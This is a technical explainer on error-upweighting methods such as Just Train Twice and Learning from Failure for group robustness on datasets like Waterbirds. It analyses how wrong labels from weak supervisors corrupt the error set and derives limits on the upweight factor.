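# Upweighting a model's errors when the labels come from a weak supervisor

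## What problem does error upweighting address, and what do weak labels change?

Error upweighting trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, to also work on kinds of input that are rare in its training data. One model learns the task, and the training examples it gets wrong count for more when training a second model. Just Train Twice (JTT) and Learning from Failure (LfF) both do this, and both treat every training label as correct. But labels often come from fallible sources, such as a smaller model or a hurried annotator. When a model disagrees with such a label, either may be wrong.

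### Waterbirds on land

The standard illustration is Waterbirds, an image dataset introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of photographs from an older dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), and pasting them onto backgrounds of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

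The bird is the core feature, the property of an input that determines its true label. The background is a spurious feature, an easily learned property that goes with the label in most training examples but does not determine it. Backgrounds are easy shortcuts for a model because they tend to have simple features and often fill most of the picture, as Roder and Schweighofer (2026) point out in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*.

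Two kinds of bird on two backgrounds make four groups. The true label agrees with the spurious feature in the majority groups and disagrees with it in the minority groups (some papers call these groups bias-aligned and bias-conflicting). The table gives the group sizes and the accuracy on new pictures that *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports for a common image network trained in the ordinary way.

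| Group | Status | Training images | Share | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | Majority | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | Majority | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | Minority | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | Minority | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |

Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation, looks for the model parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

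J(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

The loss ℓ grows as the model gives less probability to the label yᵢ of the input xᵢ. Every picture has the same weight in this sum, so the 56 waterbirds on land account for 56 of its 4,795 terms. A classifier that used only the background would get 4,555 training pictures right, or 95%, and all 240 minority pictures wrong. Learning about birds could improve its accuracy only on those 240.

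Real networks do learn something about the birds, but their average accuracy still overstates how well they do on some groups. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. The four accuracies in the table average 97.3% with these weights and 85.4% with equal weights. Researchers in this field therefore also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy against true labels on the group where the model does worst. Here it is 72.6%.

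The networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so lack of capacity does not explain the gap. They still classified only 60.0% of new pictures in the worst group correctly. They had fitted the rare training pictures without learning a rule that carried over to similar ones. When training stopped after a single pass through the data, accuracy on new pictures was 93.8% on average but only 6.7% in the worst group. The network also failed on the rare pictures it had just trained on, with a worst-group training accuracy of 7.1%. Error upweighting uses these training errors. A lightly trained model misclassifies nearly all of some rare group, so its errors help identify that group.

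Newer models also have this weakness. Roder and Schweighofer found that ordinary training gave 93.6% accuracy overall and 74.9% in the worst group. Their overall figures count every test picture equally instead of weighting by group. They also tested Qwen3-VL, a large model pretrained on images and text, without training it on the dataset. They instructed it to ignore the background, and it scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% in the worst group.

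The same pattern appears in data other than composite pictures of birds. In a set of 162,770 celebrity portraits, hair colour correlates with gender, and only 1,387 portraits show blond men. Liu and colleagues trained a hair colour classifier on this set that was 95.6% accurate on average but only 47.2% accurate on blond men. In online comments, toxicity correlates with mentions of certain demographic groups, and a toxicity classifier was 92.6% accurate on average but 57.4% accurate on its worst group.

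If the group of every training example is recorded, the direct remedy is to minimise the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. On Waterbirds this brings worst-group accuracy to 91.4%. But recording groups takes a lot of work. For the comments, an annotator would have to note every identity that each comment mentions. Error upweighting uses a model's mistakes in place of group records on the training set. A mistake here is a prediction that differs from the given label, so this substitute is only as reliable as the labels.

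### Where weak labels come from

A weak label is a label from a fallible source, called a weak supervisor, and the model trained on weak labels is called the student. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used these terms in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where they trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label examples it had not seen, and then trained a much larger model on those labels. The equivalent with birds would be a small network that learns from a few hundred checked photographs and then labels several thousand more to train a larger network.

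People may one day have to supervise models whose work they cannot judge reliably, such as a million lines of complicated code. Burns and colleagues use a stand-in for that situation that researchers can study now, in which a small model supervises a larger, more capable one. The hope is that the large model already has a good internal representation of the task from pretraining, so the labels need only draw out what it knows. The danger is that the large model also learns to reproduce the supervisor's errors, because its training rewards matching the labels.

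A more everyday reason to use weak labels is cost. In the field called weak supervision, engineers write rules, look facts up in databases or run existing models, then merge the resulting votes into one label for each example. A rule for the bird pictures might label a picture "waterbird" if its caption mentions a lake. *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision* (Shin, Cromp and colleagues, 2023) describes the full procedure, which estimates how accurate each source is without any true labels.

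Human annotators are also a weak source of labels when the work is hard or hurried. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a 2020 survey by Song, Kim and colleagues, reports that between 8.0% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are wrong. The bird photographs in Waterbirds come from CUB, which has labeling errors too. *Automated dataset generation for image recognition using the example of taxonomy* (2018) quotes the makers of a later bird collection, who found paid crowd workers "alarmingly poor" at telling similar species apart and put CUB's error rate at over 4%. Researchers obtained corrected CUB labels for *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a study of fine-grained image classification, and had to drop 252 pictures whose real species was not among the dataset's 200.

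These errors are in the species labels, and most of them probably do no harm in Waterbirds, because a gull mislabeled as another species of gull still counts as a waterbird. Some could put a bird in the wrong class, though, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes tests on a "Corrected Waterbirds" with repaired labels. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so correcting a few labels could matter.

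### Random and systematic errors

The damage from wrong labels depends on where they fall as well as how many there are. Song and colleagues distinguish two kinds of label noise. In instance-independent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends at most on the example's true class. If that chance is also the same for all classes, the noise is symmetric, meaning that labels are wrong at random and every group is affected at the same rate. In instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label varies with the input itself, so the errors are systematic and follow some feature of the image, possibly the background.

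Let e_maj be the share of majority examples that the supervisor labels wrongly, and e_min the same share for minority examples. If the label noise is random, the two shares are equal, apart from chance.

Two supervisors can each label 95% of the 4,795 training pictures correctly but differ in which pictures they get wrong. If one errs at random, its e_maj and e_min are both 5%, and it mislabels about 228 majority pictures and 12 of the 240 minority ones. If the other has learned only the background, its e_maj is 0 and its e_min is 100%, so it mislabels every minority picture and no majority ones. Its labels include no waterbirds on land, because it labels every picture with a forest behind it "landbird".

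In this dataset, errors that depend only on the class affect the majority and minority pictures almost equally, much as random errors do. Waterbirds make up about 23% of each group, so a supervisor that often mistook waterbirds for landbirds, at the same rate on both backgrounds, would have nearly equal error rates on the two groups. The rates differ substantially only if the errors depend on the background.

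Real supervisors are likely to make systematic errors. Shin and colleagues describe a bank that labels loan applicants by a threshold on the credit score. The rule may work well for people born in the country and badly for immigrants, who have had less time to build up a credit history. In their mathematical model, each labelling rule is most accurate at a central input and becomes less accurate with distance from it, eventually doing no better than chance. They tested the idea on Adult, a dataset common in fairness research, using rules they wrote themselves. One rule was 90–100% accurate in one group and 60–70% accurate in the other.

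People also make systematic errors. When experts rechecked the animal pictures in ImageNet, a very large image collection, for *Bugs in the Data* (2022), they found that 90% of the pictures in the European goldfinch class were mislabeled, and most of those showed the American goldfinch. The annotators evidently relied on the name or on the goldfinch they knew.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) describes two ways a weak model can pick up a spurious feature. The first is through the labelled data it was trained on. If that data had few waterbirds on land, the model will tend to rely on the background. The second is through the unlabelled examples it then has to label, which may have a different share of rare cases. Burns and colleagues likewise class their weak models' errors as instance-dependent and call them much harder to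 address than uniform noise. Song and colleagues report in their survey that most methods for noisy labels deal with instance-independent noise. Success against random errors is therefore only partial evidence that a method will cope with a weak model's labels.

### Four kinds of training example

Majority and minority are matters of the true label, whatever label the supervisor gives. A waterbird on land stays a minority example when somebody calls it a landbird. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, keep the two kinds of label apart in the same way, with one symbol for the true label and another for the corrupted one. Every training example then falls into one of four cells, and Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, observe that training should treat them differently. With birds on land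 as the example, the ideal treatment would be this:

| | Right weak label | Wrong weak label |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority** (landbird on land) | Label "landbird": learn from it at ordinary weight | Label "waterbird": correct the label, or drop the example |
| **Minority** (waterbird on land) | Label "waterbird": give it extra weight | Label "landbird": correct the label and then give extra weight; failing that, drop it |

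A learner that knew the true labels could follow the table, but one with only weak labels has to guess the cell, and the usual clue is whether the example is hard for a model to fit. Research on noisy labels and research on rare groups use this clue to support remedies that Ahn and Yun call "exact opposites". Oh and colleagues note that methods for noisy labels rely on low-loss examples, because these are probably clean, while methods for rare groups concentrate on high-loss examples, because the spurious feature does not explain them.

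An example whose label the model fails to predict may be a rare case with a correct label or a common case with a wrong one. For instance, a gull in front of a forest might be correctly labelled "waterbird", and a sparrow in front of the same forest might be given that label by mistake. A model that classifies by background fits both labels equally badly. Only the bird distinguishes the two images, and the model has not yet learned to use it.

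## How do Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure choose what to upweight?

JTT and LfF both treat a badly fitted example as a probable minority example. JTT chooses once which training examples get extra weight. LfF gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and revises it throughout training.

### Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues describe JTT in four steps:

1. Train an identification model on the whole training set in the ordinary way, but only for T epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data).
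2. Collect the error set E, which holds every training example whose given label differs from the identification model's prediction.
3. Build a new training set that contains each member of E λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a second network, the final model, on this enlarged set in the ordinary way.

The final model therefore minimises

J(θ) = λ Σ_{i in E} ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) + Σ_{i not in E} ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

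where ℓ is the same loss as in ordinary training. If the upweight factor λ is 1, this is ordinary training again. If λ is 100, one misclassified picture counts as much as a hundred others. Only the final model makes predictions afterwards.

The identification model has to stop early because a network trained for long enough fits every training example. The networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence made no mistakes on the training pictures, so their error set would have been empty and step 4 would have changed nothing. If the model stops too soon, its mistakes are less informative about which groups are hard. Liu and colleagues varied T between 20 and 100 epochs on Waterbirds and found that the final model's worst-group accuracy was high for T between 40 and 60 and fell on either side. The method needs a point in training when the network already relies on the background but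 has not yet memorised the exceptions.

The paper's appendix gives the values chosen for four datasets. Of these, only MultiNLI has not come up already. Given a pair of sentences, the classifier has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word such as "never", which often accompanies a contradiction.

| Dataset | T (epochs) | λ |
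|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 100 |
| CelebA (celebrity portraits) | 1 | 50 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 2 | 6 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 2 | 6 |

Sixty epochs can count as stopping early on Waterbirds because the dataset is small. Sixty passes through its 4,795 pictures come to about 288,000 presentations, the same order of magnitude as one pass through the 162,770 portraits in CelebA. For JTT on Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the rate they chose for ordinary training, and a far stronger penalty on large parameters, both of which slow memorisation. They picked all these settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with recorded groups, so JTT still needs group records for validation, though not for training.

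### Learning from Failure

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) had proposed LfF a year earlier in *Learning from Failure*, based on an observation about the order in which networks learn. They coloured the MNIST digits so that in 99% of the training images each digit had its own typical colour. A network trained to name the digit got only 50.3% of test images right when digit and colour were unrelated, while a network trained on images without the pairing scored 96.4%. When they trained a network to name the colour instead, the pairing did no harm, and accuracy was 99.97%. A spurious feature causes trouble if it is easier to learn than the core feature. In that case, the loss on majority examples quickly drops to almost zero, while the loss on minority examples rises at first and only later begins to fall.

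LfF exaggerates this difference on purpose. It trains two networks side by side on the same batches of data: a biased model, which has the role of JTT's identification model, and a debiased model, which is the one to keep. The biased model minimises generalized cross-entropy (GCE):

GCE = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, GCE turns into ordinary cross-entropy, −log p. The difference between the two losses is easiest to see in their gradients, which determine how far each example moves the model's parameters:

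gradient of GCE = p^q × gradient of cross-entropy

Nam and colleagues set q to 0.7. If the model gives an example's label a probability of 0.95, that example keeps 96% of its ordinary influence, while an example whose label gets 0.05 keeps only 12%. The biased model keeps learning mostly from examples it already gets right, so it stays dependent on the easy feature.

Zhang and Sabuncu introduced GCE in 2018 as a loss for training on noisy labels. It gives less weight to examples with labels to which the model assigns low probability. This protects against noise, since a model that has learned the main pattern usually assigns low probability to a wrong label. LfF uses the same property to make the biased model fail on minority examples, then gives those failures a high weight when training the debiased model. A wrong label that GCE keeps the biased model from learning can therefore get a high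 weight too.

The debiased model trains with ordinary cross-entropy (CE), multiplied for each example by

W = CE_biased / (CE_biased + CE_debiased)

Suppose that early in training the two models receive images of a gull on a lake and a gull in a forest, both correctly labelled "waterbird". The probabilities in this example are invented, and the rest follows from the formula.

| Picture | Biased model's p | Debiased model's p | CE_biased | CE_debiased | W |
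|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull on a lake (easy) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Gull in a forest (hard) | 0.05 | 0.40 | 3.00 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The forest gull gets about six times the weight of the lake gull. The forest gull's weight rises to 0.97 if the debiased model later gives it a probability of 0.90. A picture that both models fit equally well or equally badly gets a weight of 0.5. To keep the weights stable, Nam and colleagues compute them from a moving average of each example's losses.

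Learning from Failure depends heavily on GCE. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased model with GCE, the debiased model scored 74.0% on the coloured digits. With ordinary cross-entropy it scored 49.9%, no better than ordinary training. They attribute this to the biased model also learning something about the digits under cross-entropy, so that its errors no longer identify the minority examples. JTT has no special loss and relies on early stopping and the penalty on large parameters to keep its identification model from learning too much.

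Nam and colleagues compare their observation with work on noisy labels. Arpit and colleagues reported in 2017 that networks learn the common patterns in correctly labelled examples before they memorise the mislabelled ones. An example that a network learns late may therefore be rare or mislabelled. LfF treats late-learned examples as rare, which is reasonable only when few labels are wrong.

### Fixed and recomputed weights

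CVaR DRO (distributionally robust optimisation of the conditional value at risk) is an older method that favours badly fitted examples and needs only one model. It minimises the average loss over the fraction α of training examples that currently have the highest loss. Liu and colleagues got the best validation results on Waterbirds with α = 0.2, which means training on the 959 pictures the model currently fits worst. JTT also concentrates on high-loss examples, but it fixes the list before it trains the final model.

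On Waterbirds, CVaR DRO raised worst-group accuracy only from 72.6% to 75.9%. Liu and colleagues found that waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of its high-loss set during training, compared with 19% of JTT's error set. At some points the high-loss set included only about 20% of all the waterbirds on land, while JTT's error set held nearly 90% of them throughout. A likely reason for the small gain is that once the model fits a waterbird on land, that picture leaves the high-loss set and loses its weight, so the model can go back to using the background.

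To test whether changing the list of upweighted examples during training hurts performance, Just Train Twice evaluates a version of JTT that is more like CVaR DRO. This version replaces the error set with the final model's current errors every K epochs, with the other settings retuned for each K.

| Error set recomputed | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| Every 10 epochs | 77.1% |
| Every 20 epochs | 72.1% |
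| Every 30 epochs | 86.8% |
| Every 50 epochs | 88.6% |
| Never (standard JTT) | 86.7% |

Liu and colleagues found that changing the error set frequently made results much worse, but recomputing it every 50 epochs worked slightly better than never recomputing it. The two-point advantage may be chance, since they report no error bars for this test. The results support avoiding frequent changes, which is a narrower claim than their conclusion that holding the error set fixed appears to be critical.

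LfF recomputes its weights at every step, but the numerator of W is the loss of a separate biased model. As the debiased model learns the forest gull, the gull's weight rises from 0.77 to 0.97, whereas CVaR DRO would drop the picture. Liu and colleagues still consider training two models jointly a source of instability, and they present JTT's single list as the simpler design.

### Results with correct labels

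In 2021, Liu and colleagues published the comparison that later work cites most often. They trained a ResNet-50 with each method and tuned every method on a validation set with recorded groups. For group DRO, which minimises the worst group's loss, they used the image results from Sagawa and colleagues.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
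|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.3% | 72.6% | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| CVaR DRO | 96.0% | 75.9% | 82.5% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 91.2% | 78.0% | 85.1% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 93.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO (uses group labels) | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO on Waterbirds, and 81% on CelebA. Its average accuracy was lower than ordinary training's by 4.0 points on Waterbirds and 7.6 on CelebA. On the text datasets, worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9% to 72.6% for the sentence pairs and from 57.4% to 69.3% for the comments. Liu and colleagues note that simply balancing the two labels does about as well as group DRO on the comments, so JTT's gain there is less impressive than it looks.

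LfF's lower scores in this table come from runs by Liu and colleagues, who developed the competing method, JTT, but they used the original LfF code and tuned q, which Nam and colleagues had not done. In the same runs, LfF also had lower worst-group accuracy than JTT on both text datasets, with 70.2% on the sentence pairs and 58.8% on the comments. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025), in *VB-Mitigator*, argue that such methods are hard to compare fairly because studies implement and evaluate them differently. They put LfF, JTT and ten others into one code base so that researchers can test them under the same protocol.

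Recent tests of JTT are less favourable than the original ones. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, reran it on four datasets in which they had controlled the spurious correlation. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. When they chose the settings without group labels, JTT raised AUC on a simple digit task from 0.792 to 0.925 but did not beat ordinary training on the other three datasets. On chest X-rays, it scored 0.734, compared with 0.740 for ordinary training. When they used suitable group labels to choose the settings, JTT's X-ray score rose to 0.791. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) reran JTT on another version of coloured MNIST and reported an average accuracy of 99.6% but only 69.6% in the worst group.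 Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, argue that evaluations like the one in the JTT paper overestimate practical robustness, because their validation sets contain plenty of minority examples.

The 2021 figures, which researchers still copy into their comparisons, come from an older network. *A²* (2026), a study of self-supervised image models, lists them beside results for newer networks. A vision transformer with 86 million parameters reached 94.0% accuracy in the worst group with a method that uses group labels, and one with 1.1 billion parameters reached 94.9% on pictures cropped to the centre, where the birds in this dataset tend to be. The 2021 table is useful for comparing methods on equal terms, but it does not show how well current image models can do on Waterbirds.

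### Who is in the error set

Liu and colleagues had group labels for the training data and used them after training to examine the error set. On Waterbirds, its recall was 87.5%, the share of the worst group (waterbirds on land) that it contained. Its precision, the share of its members that belonged to that group, was only 19.1%.

These percentages can be converted into approximate numbers of pictures. The training set has 56 waterbirds on land, and 87.5% of 56 is 49. If those 49 are 19.1% of the error set, the whole set has about 257 pictures. The numbers for the other groups can be calculated from each group's enrichment, which Liu and colleagues also report and which is the group's share of the error set divided by its share of the training data. The last column of the table shows what the final model trains on when each picture in the error set counts 100 times.

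| Group | Training images | In the error set | Part of the group | Share of training weight at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | about 49 | 87.5% | 16% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | about 69 | 37% | 23% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | about 136 | 13% | 48% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | about 4 | 0.1% | 13% |

More than half of the examples in the error set are majority examples, nearly all of them waterbirds on water. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network misclassifies these because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set, so a lightly trained network tends to predict "landbird".

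Even so, the reweighting makes the background a poor shortcut. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the original training set but on only 61% of the reweighted one. Always answering "waterbird" would do slightly better, at 64%. The final model has to learn about the birds themselves to do much better than that.

Precision was lower still on the other datasets, at 9.4% on CelebA, 7.8% on the comments and 2.2% on the sentence pairs. For the comments, the enrichment figures also help explain why balancing the labels works so well. The identification model had in effect picked out the rarer label. Toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mentioned, and non-toxic ones were almost absent.

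Further tests suggest that the majority examples in the error set are useful. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. They also used the true group labels to upweight all the minority examples and nothing else. Worst-group accuracy was then 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below JTT's 86.7% and 81.1%. A perfect detector of minority examples would therefore have produced a worse error set than the identification model did, at least with a single weight for all of them. Part of JTT's benefit comes from correcting the imbalance between the labels, and repeating the 136 waterbirds on water helps correct it.

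### The swap test

The mix of groups matters a lot, so Liu and colleagues tested whether the particular pictures from each group matter too. They replaced every example in the Waterbirds error set with a random training example from the same group, such as a waterbird on land with another waterbird on land. This kept the number from each group the same. Worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, from 86.7% to 86%.

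Coarser swaps lowered worst-group accuracy more. Replacing the majority members with random majority examples, without keeping waterbirds and landbirds apart, caused a marked drop, probably because it removes most of the extra weight on waterbirds. About 136 of the roughly 140 majority members are waterbirds, but a random draw of 140 majority pictures would contain only about 32. Replacing minority members with random minority examples lowered accuracy only slightly.

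On this evidence, the identification model's errors help because of the proportions in which they upweight the four groups, and it hardly matters which particular images are included. This comes from a single dataset, but it fits the low precision figures. Upweighting an image unnecessarily does little harm if its label is right, because a model trained on a hundred copies of a correctly labelled gull on a lake still learns to associate a gull with "waterbird".

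The swap test assumes that pictures from the same group are interchangeable, and wrong labels break that assumption. If the supervisor labels a sparrow in a forest "waterbird", the sparrow enters the error set of a model that relies on the background, and its wrong label counts a hundred times. When the labels were correct, only about 4 of the 3,498 landbirds on land entered the error set. If some were wrong, most of the mislabelled landbirds on land would enter it too. Replacing the sparrow with a random landbird on land would usually replace a wrong label with a correct one, so the swap could raise accuracy considerably. The usual precision figure might not reveal the problem, because Liu and colleagues define groups by the background and the given label. By that definition the sparrow is a waterbird on land, so including it would make the error set look more precise.

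## What does upweighting do to a training set with wrong labels?

The harm from a mislabelled sparrow picture depends on the ratio of such pictures to correctly labelled minority pictures in the error set, and on how much weight λ gives them. In a simple enough task, we can calculate both exactly by counting. The derivation below does not come from the literature, and its assumptions hold only roughly for real data.

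### The make-up of the error set

Suppose a task has two classes, and every example has a background that suggests one of them. Let p now stand for the share of minority examples. The supervisor makes errors at random within each group, at rate e_maj in the majority and e_min in the minority. The identification model has learned only the background, so an example enters the error set exactly when its weak label differs from the class its background suggests.

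| Example | Weak label agrees with background? | In the error set? | Share of all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, right label | Yes | No | (1 − p)(1 − e_maj) |
| Majority, wrong label | No | Yes | (1 − p) · e_maj |
| Minority, right label | No | Yes | p(1 − e_min) |
| Minority, wrong label | Yes | No | p · e_min |

In the last row, the supervisor mislabels a waterbird in a forest as a "landbird". The identification model also predicts "landbird", so the picture stays out of the error set, and the method treats it like an ordinary landbird on land.

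With groups defined by the true label, the error set's precision and recall for the whole minority are:

precision = p(1 − e_min) / [p(1 − e_min) + (1 − p) · e_maj]

recall = 1 − e_min

Here are three supervisors for a dataset in which 5% of the examples belong to the minority, as in Waterbirds.

| Supervisor | e_maj | e_min | Labels right overall | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs at random | 0.10 | 0.10 | 90.0% | 32% | 90% |
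| Leans on the background | 0.05 | 0.60 | 92.3% | 30% | 40% |
| Relies on the background entirely | 0.05 | 1.00 | 90.3% | 0% | 0% |

Overall label accuracy is a poor guide to whether the error set will contain the minority examples that upweighting is meant to reach. The random supervisor and the one that relies entirely on the background have nearly the same overall accuracy, but the random supervisor's error set contains 90% of the minority, while the other's contains only mislabelled majority examples. The third supervisor, which leans on the background without relying on it entirely, has the most accurate labels, yet its error set misses most of the minority.

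Even the random supervisor's error set is about two-thirds wrong labels, because the majority is so much larger than the minority. The 10% of majority examples it mislabels make up 9.5% of the data, while the 90% of minority examples it labels correctly make up only 4.5%. If the supervisor's error rate is the same in both groups, wrong labels make up half of the error set when that rate equals the minority's share of the data, p, and more than half when it is higher, so a rarer minority takes less label noise to reach half.

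In the Waterbirds training set, randomly flipping 10% of the labels would mislabel about 350 of the 3,498 landbirds on land as waterbirds and leave about 50 of the 56 waterbirds on land correctly labeled. An identification model that classified birds by background would put all of these pictures, about 400 in total, into the error set, and seven out of eight of them would be landbirds.

### How large λ can be

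Wrong labels in the error set do not by themselves ruin the final model. Correctly labelled landbirds on land still outnumber mislabelled ones nine to one. If the final model cannot distinguish the two groups, it has to predict the same label for both, whichever has the greater total weight.

In the majority, right labels have weight 1 and wrong labels have weight λ. Right labels stay ahead as long as 1 − e_maj is greater than λ · e_maj, that is, as long as

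λ < (1 − e_maj) / e_maj

In the minority, the right labels are the ones in the error set. They get ahead when λ(1 − e_min) is greater than e_min, that is, when

λ > e_min / (1 − e_min)

The upper limit on λ is 19 if the supervisor mislabels 5% of the majority, 9 at 10%, 4 at 20% and 2.3 at 30%. Equivalently, a given λ allows a majority error rate of at most 1/(1 + λ). Just Train Twice used a λ of 100 on Waterbirds, which allows about 1%, 50 on CelebA, which allows about 2%, and 6 on the online comments, which allows 14%. The survey by Song, Kim and colleagues put the lowest error rate in real datasets at 8%, which is too high for the λ used on either image dataset. At 10% random noise and λ = 100, the 350 mislabelled landbirds on land would weigh as much as 35,000 pictures, compared with 3,148 for the correctly labelled ones.

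Any λ between the two limits lets right labels win in both groups. Such a λ exists only if the lower limit is below the upper one:

e_min / (1 − e_min) < (1 − e_maj) / e_maj

Multiplying out reduces this to e_maj + e_min < 1.

| Supervisor | e_maj + e_min | Lower limit on λ | Upper limit on λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs at random | 0.20 | 0.11 | 9 |
| Leans on the background | 0.65 | 1.5 | 19 |
| Relies on the background entirely | 1.05 | None is high enough | 19 |

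When the supervisor leans on the background, moderate upweighting can correct a group that the supervisor mostly mislabels, which ordinary training cannot do. Of 100 waterbirds on land, this supervisor calls 60 "landbird", so at λ = 1 the wrong labels outweigh the right ones. At λ = 5, the 40 right labels have a total weight of 200 and outweigh the 60 wrong ones. Of 100 landbirds on land, 5 have wrong labels, and their total weight of 25 is still well below that of the 95 right ones. Upweighting works here because a "waterbird" label in front of a forest is informative even from a supervisor that rarely gives it. At λ = 25, however, the 5 wrong labels have a total weight of 125 and outweigh the right ones in the majority group, landbirds on land.

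The supervisor that relies entirely on the background mislabels every waterbird on land, so there are no correctly labeled examples of them to upweight. A λ above 19 would only add errors in the majority to those in the minority.

The right labels have the same lead over the wrong ones in both groups when λ is the square root of the product of the two limits. For the supervisor that relies on the background, this λ is about 5.3 and gives the right labels 78% of the weight in each group. If errors are random, it is exactly 1, which means no upweighting. In that case the right labels already outweigh the wrong ones in both groups, and any increase in λ reduces their lead in the majority group.

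This count leaves out that networks learn the background more easily than the bird. With the random supervisor and λ = 1, a rule based on the bird agrees with only 4% more of the total weight than a rule based on the background. A gain that small does little to push a network toward the harder rule. At λ = 5 the difference is 14%. A λ somewhat above 1 could therefore help a real network, but the upper limit of 9 still applies.

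### Beyond the upper limit

When λ is above both limits, the wrong labels outweigh the right ones in the majority, and the right labels outweigh the wrong ones in the minority. In both groups, the label with more weight is then the opposite of the one that matches the background. The best-fitting rule therefore calls every bird on water a landbird and every bird on land a waterbird. This rule is right about the whole minority and wrong about the whole majority, so its accuracy would be 5% with groups weighted by their share of the training set.

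Upweighting errors when some labels are wrong can push accuracy below chance, whereas ordinary label noise pulls it down towards chance. Oh and colleagues tested JTT on an artificial dataset with 1,000 majority examples and five minority ones, in which each training example had a 20% chance of being given a random label. JTT's decision boundary fitted the minority examples but not the majority. On Waterbirds with 20% of the labels flipped, JTT's average accuracy was 13.5%, far below the 50% expected by chance.

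Results in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) allow a rough test of the upper limit. The paper tests RAD (regularised annotation of domains), a relative of JTT that retrains only a network's last layer. RAD fits a heavily penalised linear classifier, collects its mistakes and counts them λ times when it fits a second one. For each dataset and noise level, Stromberg and colleagues chose λ from a short list. The table compares these lists with the upper limits, which for random errors are 9, 4 and 2.3.

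| Dataset | λ values tried | Below the limit at 10% noise | At 20% noise | At 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, CelebA | 5, 10, 25, 50 | 5 | None | None |
| Coloured MNIST (two classes) | 1, 3, 20, 30 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 1 |
| Online comments | 1, 3, 6, 10 | 1, 3, 6 | 1, 3 | 1 |

RAD's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA was still about 80% at 10% noise but collapsed at 20%, the level at which every λ on the list was too high. It never collapsed on coloured MNIST, where the list included low values. The comments dataset fits this pattern less well, because accuracy dropped sharply at 30% noise even though the list included λ = 1, which is ordinary training. The paper does not report which λ was chosen in each case, so the agreement on the other three datasets is only suggestive.

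The upper limit on λ depends only on errors in the majority. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines noise as it is defined here, with a separate error rate for each group, and studies a case in which only minority groups have wrong labels, at rates up to 60%. The paper shows that this noise badly hurts a method that corrects labels by looking at similar examples. Based on the count, error upweighting should tolerate it. If e_maj is 0, no wrong label enters the error set, so λ has no upper limit, and at e_min = 0.6 any λ above 1.5 would be enough. The paper does not run JTT on noisy labels, so it does not test this prediction.

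### More than two classes

With C classes, a wrong label can be any of C − 1 classes. We assume that the supervisor's errors are spread evenly over them, which is the noise model Jo and colleagues give for the general case. Ahn and Yun instead redraw a label from all C classes, including the true one, so with ten classes their 10% noise makes only 9% of the labels wrong.

A mislabelled majority example still enters the error set whichever wrong class it gets. But the wrong labels now compete with each other as well as with the right one. Each wrong class has a weight of only λ · e_maj / (C − 1), so the right label stays ahead if

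λ < (C − 1)(1 − e_maj) / e_maj

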